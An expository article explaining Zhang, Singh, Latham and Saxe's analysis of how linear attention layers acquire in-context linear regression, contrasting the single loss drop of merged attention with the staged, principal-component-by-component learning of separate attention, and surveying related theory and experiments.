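# Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention: The Results of Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe

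## What does the paper ask, and which model does it solve?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to solve a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with translation. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model such as GPT-3 writes "dog". In in-weight learning, the network instead stores the answer to a task in its weights during training and doesn't use examples in the input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can learn in both ways.

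A transformer acquires in-context learning during training, as gradient descent adjusts its weights step by step to lower the loss (the average prediction error). In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Yedi Zhang, Aaditya Singh, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe ask what path the network takes as it acquires this ability. They first posted the paper in January 2025 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). To get an exact answer, they leave out most of the transformer and study a single simplified attention layer trained on one kind of task.

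### The puzzle

The best-known observation behind the question comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th (a token is a word or a piece of one). Early on, the gap was below 0.15 nats, a unit of loss. Somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. For the large models, that window is perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. The loss curve has a visible bump in the same window, which is also when induction heads form. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The training schedule, including the learning rate and weight decay, did not change at that point. Olsson and colleagues had only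 about 15 snapshots for the large models, so the coincidence in time is weaker evidence there.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later found, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, that the gap in loss between the 500th and the 50th token is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a handful of examples. Few-shot accuracy depends mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, though many of these start out as induction heads. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* studies a few-shot task, so the 2022 curve is better read as motivation for the paper than as something the paper explains.

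The timing of the jump is quite regular. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) used only batch size and context size to predict when induction heads form. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points, and model size made no significant difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the waiting time before the jump grows with the square of the context length.

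Theory, meanwhile, had mostly studied models after training. Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer on random linear functions of 20 variables and tested it on new ones. With 40 examples in the prompt, its normalized squared error was 0.0006, close to that of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. Memorization cannot explain this, because the model was trained on 32 million random functions, and answering with the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, then constructed weights that make one simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and found that training arrives at equivalent weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved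 that training such a layer reaches the lowest possible loss, and derived what the trained layer computes.

These results show where training converges, but they don't establish whether the loss falls gradually, in one sudden drop or in several. Some theorists had found stages in the training of ordinary attention, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many of them needed strong assumptions, such as training one layer at a time or restricting the weights.

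### The task

The training task is in-context linear regression, in the tradition of Garg and colleagues. Every training sequence has its own hidden rule, the task vector w, a list of D numbers that come fresh from the standard normal distribution N(0, I). The sequence contains N pairs (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xₙ is a vector of D numbers from the normal distribution N(0, Λ), and yₙ = w·xₙ, with no noise. Last comes a query x_q, from the same distribution as the other inputs but without its y. The network outputs a guess ŷ, and the loss is the squared error on that one guess, averaged over all possible sequences:

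L = E(w·x_q − ŷ)²

The matrix Λ is the input covariance, which measures how much the inputs vary in each direction. Its eigenvectors e₁, …, e_D are the principal components of the inputs, which are perpendicular to each other, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along them. One of the paper's simulations uses D = 4, N = 31 and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the inputs have four times as much variance along e₁ as along e₄.

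Because w averages to zero, a network that ignores the examples does best by always outputting 0. Its loss is then the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 1 in that simulation. Storing a particular w in the weights doesn't help, because the next sequence has a different one. The task therefore isolates in-context learning, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose it. In a side experiment, they gave some of the sequences the same fixed task vector, and the layer also developed in-weight learning.

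### From attention to two formulas

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. Here each token is a column of numbers with xₙ above yₙ, except the final token, which has x_q above a 0 in place of the answer.

An attention layer combines information across tokens using heads, each with three weight matrices. The query matrix turns the current token into a query vector, while the key and value matrices turn every token into a key vector and a value vector. A token's score is the dot product of its key with the query. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

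Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores, here divided by N, as the weights. Weights can now be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. In exchange, the output fits on one line. Suppose that a head's value is a number v times the y entry of a token, and that its score compares xₙ with x_q through a matrix U. The head's output at the query is then

(1/N) Σₙ v yₙ xₙᵀU x_q = v βᵀU x_q, with β = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ

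(The raised T turns a column into a row, so the whole product is a single number.) The vector β is the average of y times x over the examples, and it is the only information the layer uses from them. The query token adds nothing to β because its y entry is 0.

The paper studies two ways of writing this layer. Merged attention gives each head i a single trainable matrix Uᵢ in place of the product of its key and query matrices:

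ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀUᵢ x_q

Separate attention trains keys and queries separately, as real transformers do. In its simplest version, with keys and queries of rank one, each head has one key vector kᵢ and one query vector qᵢ:

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀkᵢ qᵢᵀx_q

Since yₙ = w·xₙ, the vector β is close to Λw when the prompt has many examples. If the heads' matrices, each multiplied by its vᵢ, add up to Λ⁻¹, the output is close to w·x_q, the correct answer. The model can therefore do regression by storing Λ⁻¹, which depends only on the general distribution of the inputs, in its weights and getting information about the current w from the examples in the prompt. Despite the name "linear attention", the output is a cubic function of the input, because it multiplies yₙ, xₙ and x_q together.

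A single merged head can represent the whole inverse, but a rank-one head covers only one direction, so separate attention needs at least D heads to represent it. With D or more heads, the two formulas can express exactly the same functions, so any difference in how they train must come from how the weights enter the formula.

Both formulas omit some weights that a full attention layer has. A head's value could also depend on the x entries of a token, and its key could also depend on the y entry. Zhang and colleagues set these blocks of weights to zero at the start and prove that training leaves them there. The gradient on the value block contains the average of w, which is zero. The gradient on the key block contains averages of products of three entries of w, which are also zero because the distribution of w is symmetric around zero. Intuitively, flipping the sign of w flips the sign of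 every y in the sequence and of the correct answer. A contribution to the output that uses no y, or multiplies two of them, keeps its sign. It therefore helps with w exactly as much as it hurts with −w, so the average gradient does not move these weights away from zero. With a fixed task vector in the training data, the symmetry fails and these weights no longer stay at zero.

### Plateaus, drops and saddles

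Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, where differential equations describe how the weights change during training. In an attention layer, these equations couple many weights, but an example with two weights is enough to show the important behavior. The example comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which presents the theory the paper builds on.

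Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it to multiply by 1. Its loss is ½(1 − ab)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab)

A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so training does not change them. This network has a curve of fixed points where ab = 1 and the loss is zero, and another fixed point at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. The point at zero is a saddle, a fixed point that is not a minimum. The loss falls if a and b grow from there with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

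With small initialization, which the paper's main results assume, both weights start small and positive, close to the saddle. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other, so at first both change slowly and the loss stays on a plateau. As each weight grows, it speeds up the other, and eventually the loss drops. From a = b = 0.01, the exact solution takes about 3.5 units of time to bring the product ab up to 0.1, and only 2.2 more to bring it from 0.1 to 0.9. From a = b = 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units and the second still takes 2.2. The same smooth equation produces both the plateau and the drop, so no separate event triggers the drop.

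Saxe and colleagues solved this for deep linear networks, which stack whole weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. In these networks, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate modes, each with its own strength s, and each mode follows an equation like the one above with s in place of 1. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, so the network learns strong modes first, and the loss can alternate between plateaus and quick drops. The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and specially arranged starting weights, but simulations from small random weights followed it closely. Saxe is also the last author of the 2025 paper, which applies this theory by finding linear networks that match linear attention.

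In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training stays near one saddle for a while, leaves it quickly, and then slows down near the next. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this behavior for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. Even a simplified attention layer is therefore useful if we can follow its training from start to finish.

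With small initialization, the loss of merged attention stays on one plateau and then drops abruptly once, as the model learns the task. Separate attention with rank-one keys and queries learns the task in a series of drops with plateaus between them. On each plateau, it performs principal component regression, which is linear regression using only the few directions in which the inputs vary most. It uses one more direction after each drop.

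## Why does one form of attention learn in a single drop and the other in stages?

The difference comes from how much of the solution a single head can represent. Once a merged head starts to grow, it can bring the layer to the lowest loss. A rank-one head of separate attention learns only one principal component, and the loss then barely changes until another head grows. Zhang and colleagues show this by rewriting both forms of attention as linear networks.

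### Merged attention as a two-layer linear network

The output of merged attention, Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀUᵢx_q, is a weighted sum of products, each of which multiplies one entry of β by one entry of x_q. There are D² such products. If we list them in one long vector z = vec(βx_qᵀ), where vec stacks the columns of a matrix on top of each other, the output becomes

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ vec(Uᵢ)ᵀz

This is a two-layer linear network with z as its input and one hidden unit per head. Each entry of z is a cubic function of the original sequence, but computing z involves no trainable weights. The two formulas give the same output for every input and every setting of the weights, so gradient descent changes their weights in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-head layer and the equivalent linear network from the same starting weights, with D = 4 and N = 31, and the loss curves matched.

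Let A = Σᵢ vᵢUᵢ be the combined matrix of all the heads, so that ŷ = βᵀAx_q. Gradient flow then gives

τ dUᵢ/dt = vᵢG, τ dvᵢ/dt = ⟨Uᵢ, G⟩

Here τ sets the unit of time, and ⟨Uᵢ, G⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The matrix G is the average of the prediction error times βx_qᵀ:

G = Λ² − E(Λ̂²)AΛ

where Λ̂ is the covariance of the inputs in one particular prompt and E is the average over prompts. G measures what the layer still has to learn. It equals Λ² when the layer always outputs 0, and it is zero when the loss is as low as it can get.

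The single drop follows from these equations. If any vᵢ is nonzero, Uᵢ keeps changing until G = 0, the global minimum. If every vᵢ is zero, the output is zero. The paper therefore lists two sets of fixed points: the saddle where all the weights are zero, and the settings that reach the global minimum. (There are also fixed points where every vᵢ is zero and the Uᵢ are nonzero but perpendicular to Λ², but the output there is still zero.) Training from small weights starts near the saddle at zero, and after leaving it there is no other saddle to slow it down. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025), a follow-up paper, treats it as a general rule that a network does not learn in stages if one of its units can express the full solution.

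### The sigmoid solution

When the inputs vary equally in all directions (Λ = I) and the starting weights are vanishingly small, the equations have an exact solution, which Zhang and colleagues derive with the method that Saxe and colleagues used for linear networks. While the matrices Uᵢ are still small, they all turn toward G, which at this point is the identity matrix. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, had analyzed this effect in linear networks and named it "silent alignment": the network settles on a direction before the loss falls appreciably, and afterwards only its scale grows. The combined matrix A is then σI for a single number σ, which follows

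τ dσ/dt = 2√D σ(1 − (1 + (1+D)/N)σ)

Apart from the constants, this is the equation for the product ab in the two-weight example above. Its solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

σ(t) = e^(2√D t/τ) / [(1 + (1+D)/N)(e^(2√D t/τ) − 1) + √D/w_init²]

where w_init is the size of the starting weights. The loss depends only on σ:

L = D(1 − 2σ + (1 + (1+D)/N)σ²)

For D = 4 and N = 31, σ rises from almost 0 to 31/36, or about 0.86. The loss falls from 4 to about 0.56, which is 14 percent of its initial value.

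When the inputs have unequal variances, there is no known formula for the whole course of training, but the weights still change direction in a regular way. On the plateau, the matrices Uᵢ line up with Λ². As the loss drops, they grow and rotate toward the final solution, which is close to Λ⁻¹. With eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Λ² puts 16 times as much weight on e₁ as on e₄, whereas the final solution for N = 31 puts about 3.3 times as much on e₄ as on e₁. This rotation is consistent with Atanasov and colleagues' finding that unequal variances weaken silent alignment. A conservation law keeps the matrices of all the heads nearly parallel throughout training, so eight heads behave like one.

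### The trained layer and least squares

At the global minimum, the combined matrix is

A = (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, A multiplies by 1/(λc), where c = 1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N. For long prompts, c is close to 1, so A is close to the ideal Λ⁻¹.

For a finite prompt, the layer only approximates least squares. True least squares would use the inverse of Λ̂, the covariance of the inputs in that prompt, and with 31 noiseless examples and 4 unknowns it would recover w exactly. The layer has to use the same matrix A for every prompt, which is why 14 percent of the loss remains. Because β varies from prompt to prompt, the best fixed matrix is somewhat smaller than Λ⁻¹. The factor c expresses this shrinkage, which is strongest in the directions where the inputs vary least.

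### The fixed points of separate attention

In separate attention, the rank-one matrix kᵢqᵢᵀ takes the place of Uᵢ. The layer is now equivalent to a sum of three-layer linear networks, one per head, with the same input z. (The key's layer is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same D weights to each block of z.) The combined matrix is A = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢqᵢᵀ, G has the same formula as before, and gradient flow gives

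τ dvᵢ/dt = kᵢᵀGqᵢ, τ dkᵢ/dt = vᵢGqᵢ, τ dqᵢ/dt = vᵢGᵀkᵢ

In merged attention, a head with a nonzero vᵢ can stop changing only when G is zero. With separate keys and queries, it can also stop when G is nonzero, if Gqᵢ and Gᵀkᵢ are both zero.

This makes many more fixed points possible. Pick any subset S of the D eigenvectors, and suppose that the heads together have learned exactly those directions, so that A multiplies by 1/(λc) along each eigenvector in S and by 0 along the rest. The formula for G then simplifies to

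G = Σ λ_d² e_d e_dᵀ, summed over the eigenvectors not in S

If the keys and queries of the active heads lie entirely within the learned directions, G maps them to zero because the eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, so these heads get no gradient. An idle head, with v = 0, also gets no gradient if its key or query lies within the learned directions (a zero vector counts). When every head meets its condition, none of the weights change.

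There are 2^D subsets of the eigenvectors, and each gives a different function from prompts to predictions. With D = 4, there are 16 fixed points in function space, and many settings of the weights can produce each one. The empty and full subsets correspond to the two fixed points of merged attention. Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of the fixed points. The layer has learned nothing at the first, e₁ at the second, e₁ and e₂ at the third, and so on in order of decreasing eigenvalue. A layer that had learned only e₂ and e₄ would also be at a fixed point, but training from small weights doesn't reach it.

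### What the weights do on a plateau

To see where this order comes from, consider a head whose weights are still near zero when the layer has already learned the first m components. Its own effect on G is negligible, so its key and query follow

τ dk/dt = vGq, τ dq/dt = vGk

Suppose v is positive. Along each unlearned eigenvector e_d, the sum of the key and the query grows at rate vλ_d²/τ, while their difference shrinks at the same rate. The key and query therefore become more alike, and both turn toward the unlearned eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If v is negative, they turn in opposite directions, and the product vkqᵀ is the same. One factor of λ in the growth rate comes from β and the other from x_q, since both tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary more.

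In the example with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the growth rates on the first plateau are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. By the time the part along e₁ has grown tenfold, the parts along e₂, e₃ and e₄ have grown by factors of only 3.7, 1.8 and 1.2, so a head that started in a random direction now points mostly along e₁.

The loss barely changes while this happens, because the head contributes to the output through the product of its value, key and query. If each has grown from 0.01 to 0.1 along e₁, the product is still only 0.001, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.9997. The layer selects the component it will learn next during this flat part of the curve.

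*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of this for two-layer networks with small starting weights. For a head with three factors, the direction of the weights changes at a speed proportional to their size, while their size grows at a speed proportional to its square. When the weights are small, their direction can change a lot before the head is large enough to affect the loss.

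Which head gets ahead usually depends on chance differences in the starting weights. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues describe the early growth as a rich-get-richer process and illustrate it with the equation dv/dt = v². If v starts at 0.010 for one head and 0.009 for another, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. One head can therefore cause a drop in the loss almost by itself.

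### Reducing a drop to one equation

These observations suggest a simple pattern for the weights. During the plateau before the layer learns component m + 1, and during the drop that follows, m heads have finished growing and each holds one learned eigenvector. One more head has k = q = ve_{m+1}, with v growing from near zero. All the other heads are zero. If we put this pattern into the gradient flow equations, everything except v stays constant, and v follows

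τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³(1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N)v⁵

where λ is the eigenvalue of the component that the head is learning. The v² term drives the slow start and the rapid growth after it. The v⁵ term is negligible until v is close to its final size, and then it stops the growth. The two terms balance when v³ = 1/(λc), which is exactly what the fixed point requires along that eigenvector. For N = 31, the head that learns e₁ ends at v ≈ 1.31 and the head that learns e₄ at v ≈ 1.95, because a direction with less variance needs a larger multiplier.

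At that point G no longer has a component along the head's eigenvector, so the head stops learning, even though its value weight is large. The loss can't fall much further until another head grows from near zero, which causes another plateau. In merged attention, a large vᵢ keeps changing Uᵢ in every direction the layer has not yet learned.

### Proofs and assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that merged attention is equivalent to a linear network. They also prove that every subset of eigenvectors gives a fixed point of separate attention, and they compute the loss at each one exactly, but they do not prove that there are no other fixed points. The sigmoid solution is exact for Λ = I in the limit of vanishing starting weights. They support part of the pattern for separate attention by proving that the differences between v², |k|² and |q|² in each head never change during training, so a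 head that starts small keeps its value, key and query at nearly equal sizes.

The growth equation explains why a key and query should turn toward the next eigenvector, but it leaves out higher-order terms, and the alignment is never perfect. To derive the staged path, Zhang and colleagues assume that the weights follow the pattern exactly, then check the result by simulation. In six runs with D = 4, N = 31 and four heads, the loss paused at the predicted values. In one of these runs, the value weights also closely matched numerical solutions of the scalar equation. The assumption is natural because they prove that, at each fixed point on the path, no other weights with the same combined matrix A have a smaller total size.

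Kunin and colleagues derive the same order of components and the same plateau losses (apart from a factor of ½ in how they define the loss) with a different method. Their procedure alternates between two steps. First, the weights of the inactive heads turn toward the best match with the remaining error until one head becomes active. Then the active heads' weights adjust to minimize the loss. For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, they prove that this procedure matches gradient flow in the limit of small starting weights. There is no general proof yet.

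According to the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, diagonal linear networks are also the only case in which anyone has proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for all of training. More is known about the start of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* points to a result that can be read as describing the first saddle after the one at zero, for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Rank-one attention has this property, since doubling all its weights multiplies the output by eight. There is no proof for the later saddles, though the simulations leave little doubt about what happens in this model.

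### The regression at each stage

After m drops, the loss is

L = tr(Λ) − Σ λ_d(1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ_d)/N)⁻¹, summed over d = 1, …, m

Each drop removes a little less than the eigenvalue of the component that the layer has just learned. For the paper's example, the formula gives these losses:

| Components learned | Loss, N = 31 | Loss, very long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| e₁ | 0.64 | 0.6 |
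| e₁, e₂ | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| e₁, e₂, e₃ | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| all four | 0.14 | 0 |

With very long contexts, the loss is the sum of the eigenvalues the layer has not learned yet. Merged attention trained on the same data also ends at 0.14, because the two forms have the same global minimum.

If we stop training on one of these plateaus, the model that we get does principal component regression, and for long contexts its output is

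ŷ = Σ (w·e_d)(e_d·x_q), summed over d = 1, …, m

This is the correct answer for the part of the query that lies in the first m directions, and 0 for the rest. For example, after the second drop, the layer's output is accurate for a query along e₁ or e₂, but it is 0 for a query along e₃, whatever the examples are. The examples contain information about w along e₃, and β includes it, but the combined matrix A multiplies that part by zero.

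Principal component regression normally finds the components in the data it is fitting. This layer instead stores the components of the training distribution in its weights and takes only the information about w from the prompt. With 31 examples, its answers are too small on average, even after all four drops. They average about 90 percent of the correct value for a query along e₁ and 74 percent for one along e₄.

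A language model normally trains on predicting every token of a sequence, so it also has to answer after very few examples. Zhang and colleagues extend their formulas to this case by replacing 1/N with its average over all the context lengths. For lengths from 1 to 31, that average is about 0.13, which is equivalent to every prompt having just under 8 examples. The final loss in the example then rises from 0.14 to 0.38. In their simulations, separate attention still learned in a series of drops, with plateaus at the losses the modified formula predicts.

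## What sets the number and length of the stages, and do they appear in other networks?

The length of a plateau depends on how quickly weights near zero can grow, and the two forms of attention differ greatly in this. Merged attention multiplies two trainable factors, U and v, so near zero it behaves like the two-weight example: growth is exponential, and every tenfold increase takes the same time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the plateau lasts

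t ≈ (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w_init)

where ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ².

Separate attention multiplies three trainable factors. While v is small, the scalar equation from the previous section reduces to τ dv/dt = λ²v², which has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − λ²t/τ). The plateau therefore lasts about

t ≈ τ/(λ²v(0))

Here a small head grows slowly even relative to its own size, and half of the plateau passes before v has doubled. For the example with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two formulas give these durations:

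| | Initial weight 10⁻³ | Initial weight 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Merged attention | 37τ | 73τ |
| Separate attention, λ = 0.4 | 6,250τ | 6,250,000τ |
| Separate attention, λ = 0.1 | 100,000τ | 100,000,000τ |

Shrinking the initial weight by a factor of 1,000 doubles the length of the merged model's plateau and makes the separate model's plateaus 1,000 times as long. The time a head needs to learn a direction is inversely proportional to λ², so from the same starting value weight, it takes 16 times as long to learn the direction with λ = 0.1 as the one with λ = 0.4.

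If all four heads start with the same value weight and each already points along its own eigenvector, they don't affect each other. The drops then come at times in the ratio 1 : 1.8 : 4 : 16, so three quarters of the training time passes between the third drop and the fourth. In real runs, the heads start in random directions with unequal weights, and a head whose drop is still to come grows a little during each earlier plateau. Applying the formula to a later plateau therefore requires the value weight at the start of that plateau, which depends on all the training before it. In the simulations, later plateaus do tend to last longer, and the timing of later drops varies more from run to run.

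### Rank and the size of the starting weights

So far each head has had one key vector and one query vector. A head of rank R has R pairs of them, and all the pairs share one value weight:

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ Σᵣ βᵀkᵢᵣ qᵢᵣᵀx_q

A key or query grows at a rate proportional to this shared v. If v is about 1 in a head that has already learned a component and 0.01 in a head that has not, small keys and queries grow about 100 times as fast in the head that has. That head can therefore learn R − 1 further components in quick succession, with short plateaus or none between them. After that, another head has to grow from near zero, which takes much longer.

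Zhang and colleagues tested this with D = 8, nine heads and eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8. With R = 1, the loss paused at all eight levels above the final one. With R = 2, the long plateaus came when the layer had learned 0, 2, 4 or 6 components, and with R = 4 only when it had learned 0 or 4. A long plateau therefore occurs when the number m of learned components is a multiple of R. (The paper reverses this by writing "m that divides R".) Practitioners usually choose R so that the ranks of all the heads in a transformer layer add up to D. Such a layer would have one long plateau per head, not one per component. At R = D, a single head can learn every component, and only the first plateau is long, much as in merged attention.

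The plateaus also depend on small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues varied the initialization scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ in merged attention and from 0.02 to 0.8 in separate attention. Larger initial weights shortened every plateau. At the top of both ranges, the plateaus were gone and the loss decayed roughly exponentially from the start, which is typical of "lazy" learning, where the weights move little from their initial values. Intermediate scales gave loss curves that mixed the two shapes. They note that practical initializations often fall in this middle range, and they compare the mixed curves to those Olsson and colleagues recorded while induction heads formed.

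### Equal variances and the number of heads

A layer does not always learn two directions of equal variance at the same time, so the eigenvalues alone do not set the stages. Zhang and colleagues trained separate attention with rank-one heads on inputs with eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Some runs learned directions of equal variance without a plateau between them, but others still had plateaus. The original paper attributes these plateaus to the different random weights in each head. The follow-up, which appeared in December 2025 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, explains how they arise.

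A layer with a single rank-one head can learn only e₁ from the example data, so its loss ends at 0.64. If we put this trained head into a layer with four heads and set the other three to zero, the output and loss stay the same. The gradient is zero for every head, so the weights are at a fixed point of the wider layer. This fixed point is a saddle because the loss can fall if a second head grows along e₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that every fixed point of a narrower network gives fixed points in a wider one, for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including layers inside deep networks. Under mild conditions, a minimum of the narrow network becomes a saddle of the wide one.

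Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. For example, if two of the four heads are exactly zero, they stay at zero, and the layer trains like a layer with two heads. A small push to one idle head at the first saddle above puts the weights on this manifold. Gradient flow then takes them to the best two-head solution, which has a loss of 0.38 and is the next saddle. In a real run, the idle heads are small but not zero, so training follows the manifold closely only if one of them grows much faster than the others.

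In separate attention, the unequal starting weights of the heads are enough to cause this. The rich-get-richer growth described earlier turns a small initial lead into a large one, whether or not the eigenvalues differ. In the follow-up's main attention example, the layer has ten heads and two input dimensions of equal variance, yet its loss still falls in two drops. One head is large on the plateau between the drops, and two are large at the end.

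In linear networks, by contrast, all hidden units grow exponentially, and the strongest mode of the data grows fastest in every unit at once. The stages therefore come from differences in strength between the modes. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes equally strong, only the first plateau remained in a linear network, but the later plateaus in linear attention became shorter without disappearing. They therefore distinguish stages caused by the data, which lead to low-rank weights (many units pointing in a few directions), from stages caused by the initialization, which lead to sparse weights (a few large heads and the rest near zero).

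This changes how we should read the original account of separate attention. Heads grow one at a time because they start unequal. The eigenvalues still determine how fast a head grows and which component it tends to align with, and when they are distinct, they also strongly affect the length of each plateau.

This means the number of heads affects how long the plateaus last. If the starting weights come from a fixed distribution, the largest ones lie closer together when there are more heads. If the second head in the rich-get-richer example starts at 0.0099 instead of 0.009, it has already reached about 0.5 when the first reaches 1, which leaves hardly any time for a plateau between them. In simulations, adding heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, while adding units to a linear network had little effect. The follow-up uses only ten heads in its demonstration because the plateaus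 become very short with many more. A large attention layer might therefore learn its components in order without any visible steps in the loss.

Merged attention belongs with the linear networks here because its output is linear in each matrix Uᵢ. It has only one output, the prediction ŷ, so it has only one mode to learn. Its loss therefore drops only once, regardless of the number of heads or the eigenvalues.

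### When should a network learn in stages?

The follow-up gives two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. First, the weights must start close to an invariant manifold on which the network behaves like one that is too narrow to solve the task. Second, when the weights leave a saddle, they must stay close to a manifold on which the network behaves as if it had only one or a few more units. Merged attention fails the first condition because a single head is enough to solve the task. Large random initial weights also fail it, since they are almost never close to such a manifold.

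A network with the activation function tanh does not meet the second condition. Close to zero, tanh(x) is nearly equal to x, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights begins like a linear network, and the weights of all its neurons become proportional to each other. In a linear network, proportional neurons stay proportional and act as a single neuron. They stop being proportional in a tanh network once the weights are large enough for tanh to curve, because doubling a neuron's input weights then no longer doubles its output. As a result, training does not drive the network toward the best one-neuron solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Small starting weights and an early drop in the loss are therefore not enough to show that a network is moving between saddles.

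Stages can also appear when the initial weights are large. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell without an initial plateau, then went through plateaus and drops as the networks learned the missing directions.

They also tested the theory by training two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Both linear and ReLU networks had an intermediate plateau, which was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In theory, the plateau's length in linear networks depends on a singular value of the data. This value is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, so from equal starts the plateau for 3 and 5 should last about 2.8 times as long. The measured plateau lengths roughly followed the singular values.

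### Softmax, larger inputs and mixed tasks

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so Zhang and colleagues put it back and repeated their main simulations on the same data. The loss again dropped once with merged attention and several times with separate attention with rank-one heads, where training slowed conspicuously between drops. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two forms does not depend on removing the softmax, though the exact formulas no longer apply. In the follow-up, a linear attention layer followed by two fully connected linear layers also learned in stages, but the theory of how weights leave a saddle covers only two-layer networks.

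The stages also appeared with larger inputs. With D = 32 and D = 64, contexts of 127 examples and eight heads, the loss curves were noisier but had similar shapes. The heads in separate attention had rank 4 at D = 32 and rank 8 at D = 64. The eigenvalues were again proportional to 1/d, so at D = 64 weights grow 4,096 times as fast along the first component as along the last. The plots for separate attention cover 400,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for merged attention.

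Zhang and colleagues also let the layer memorize part of the task. They trained merged attention with D = 4 on mixtures in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the sequences had the same fixed task vector, while the rest had fresh ones. They tested in-context learning on sequences with fresh vectors and in-weight learning on sequences with the fixed one. When more of the training sequences had the fixed vector, the training loss and the in-weight test loss were lower right after the first drop.

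The layer can store the fixed vector in the weights that were zero in the pure task. If a head's value depends on the x entries of the tokens, the head can output something close to w·x_q for the fixed w without using any y. With these extra terms, the layer is no longer a linear network with z as its only input, so the argument for a single drop does not cover the mixed task. Zhang and colleagues leave the interaction between the two kinds of learning to future work.

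### Other studies of softmax transformers

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied the same kind of regression task with one layer of ordinary softmax attention. In their main experiments, the inputs had five dimensions of equal variance, each prompt contained 40 slightly noisy examples, and training ran for 500,000 steps from standard random weights. They describe no series of plateaus. Early in training, the part of each head's key-query product that compares inputs became a multiple of the identity matrix and stayed that way. From then on, only two numbers per head mattered, the size of this multiple and the weight on the y entries.

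Under the account above, we would not expect a long series of plateaus here, because the heads had full rank and the starting weights were not especially small. The solution is also close to that of linear attention. In the two-head model, the key-query multiples were about 0.13 and −0.13, and the weights on y were about 3.5 and −3.5. For scores this small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the parts common to both heads cancel. The remainder is about 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 = 0.91 times βᵀx_q, apart from a small correction for the average input. The formula for linear attention gives a factor of 0.87 for the same dimensions and prompt length without noise.

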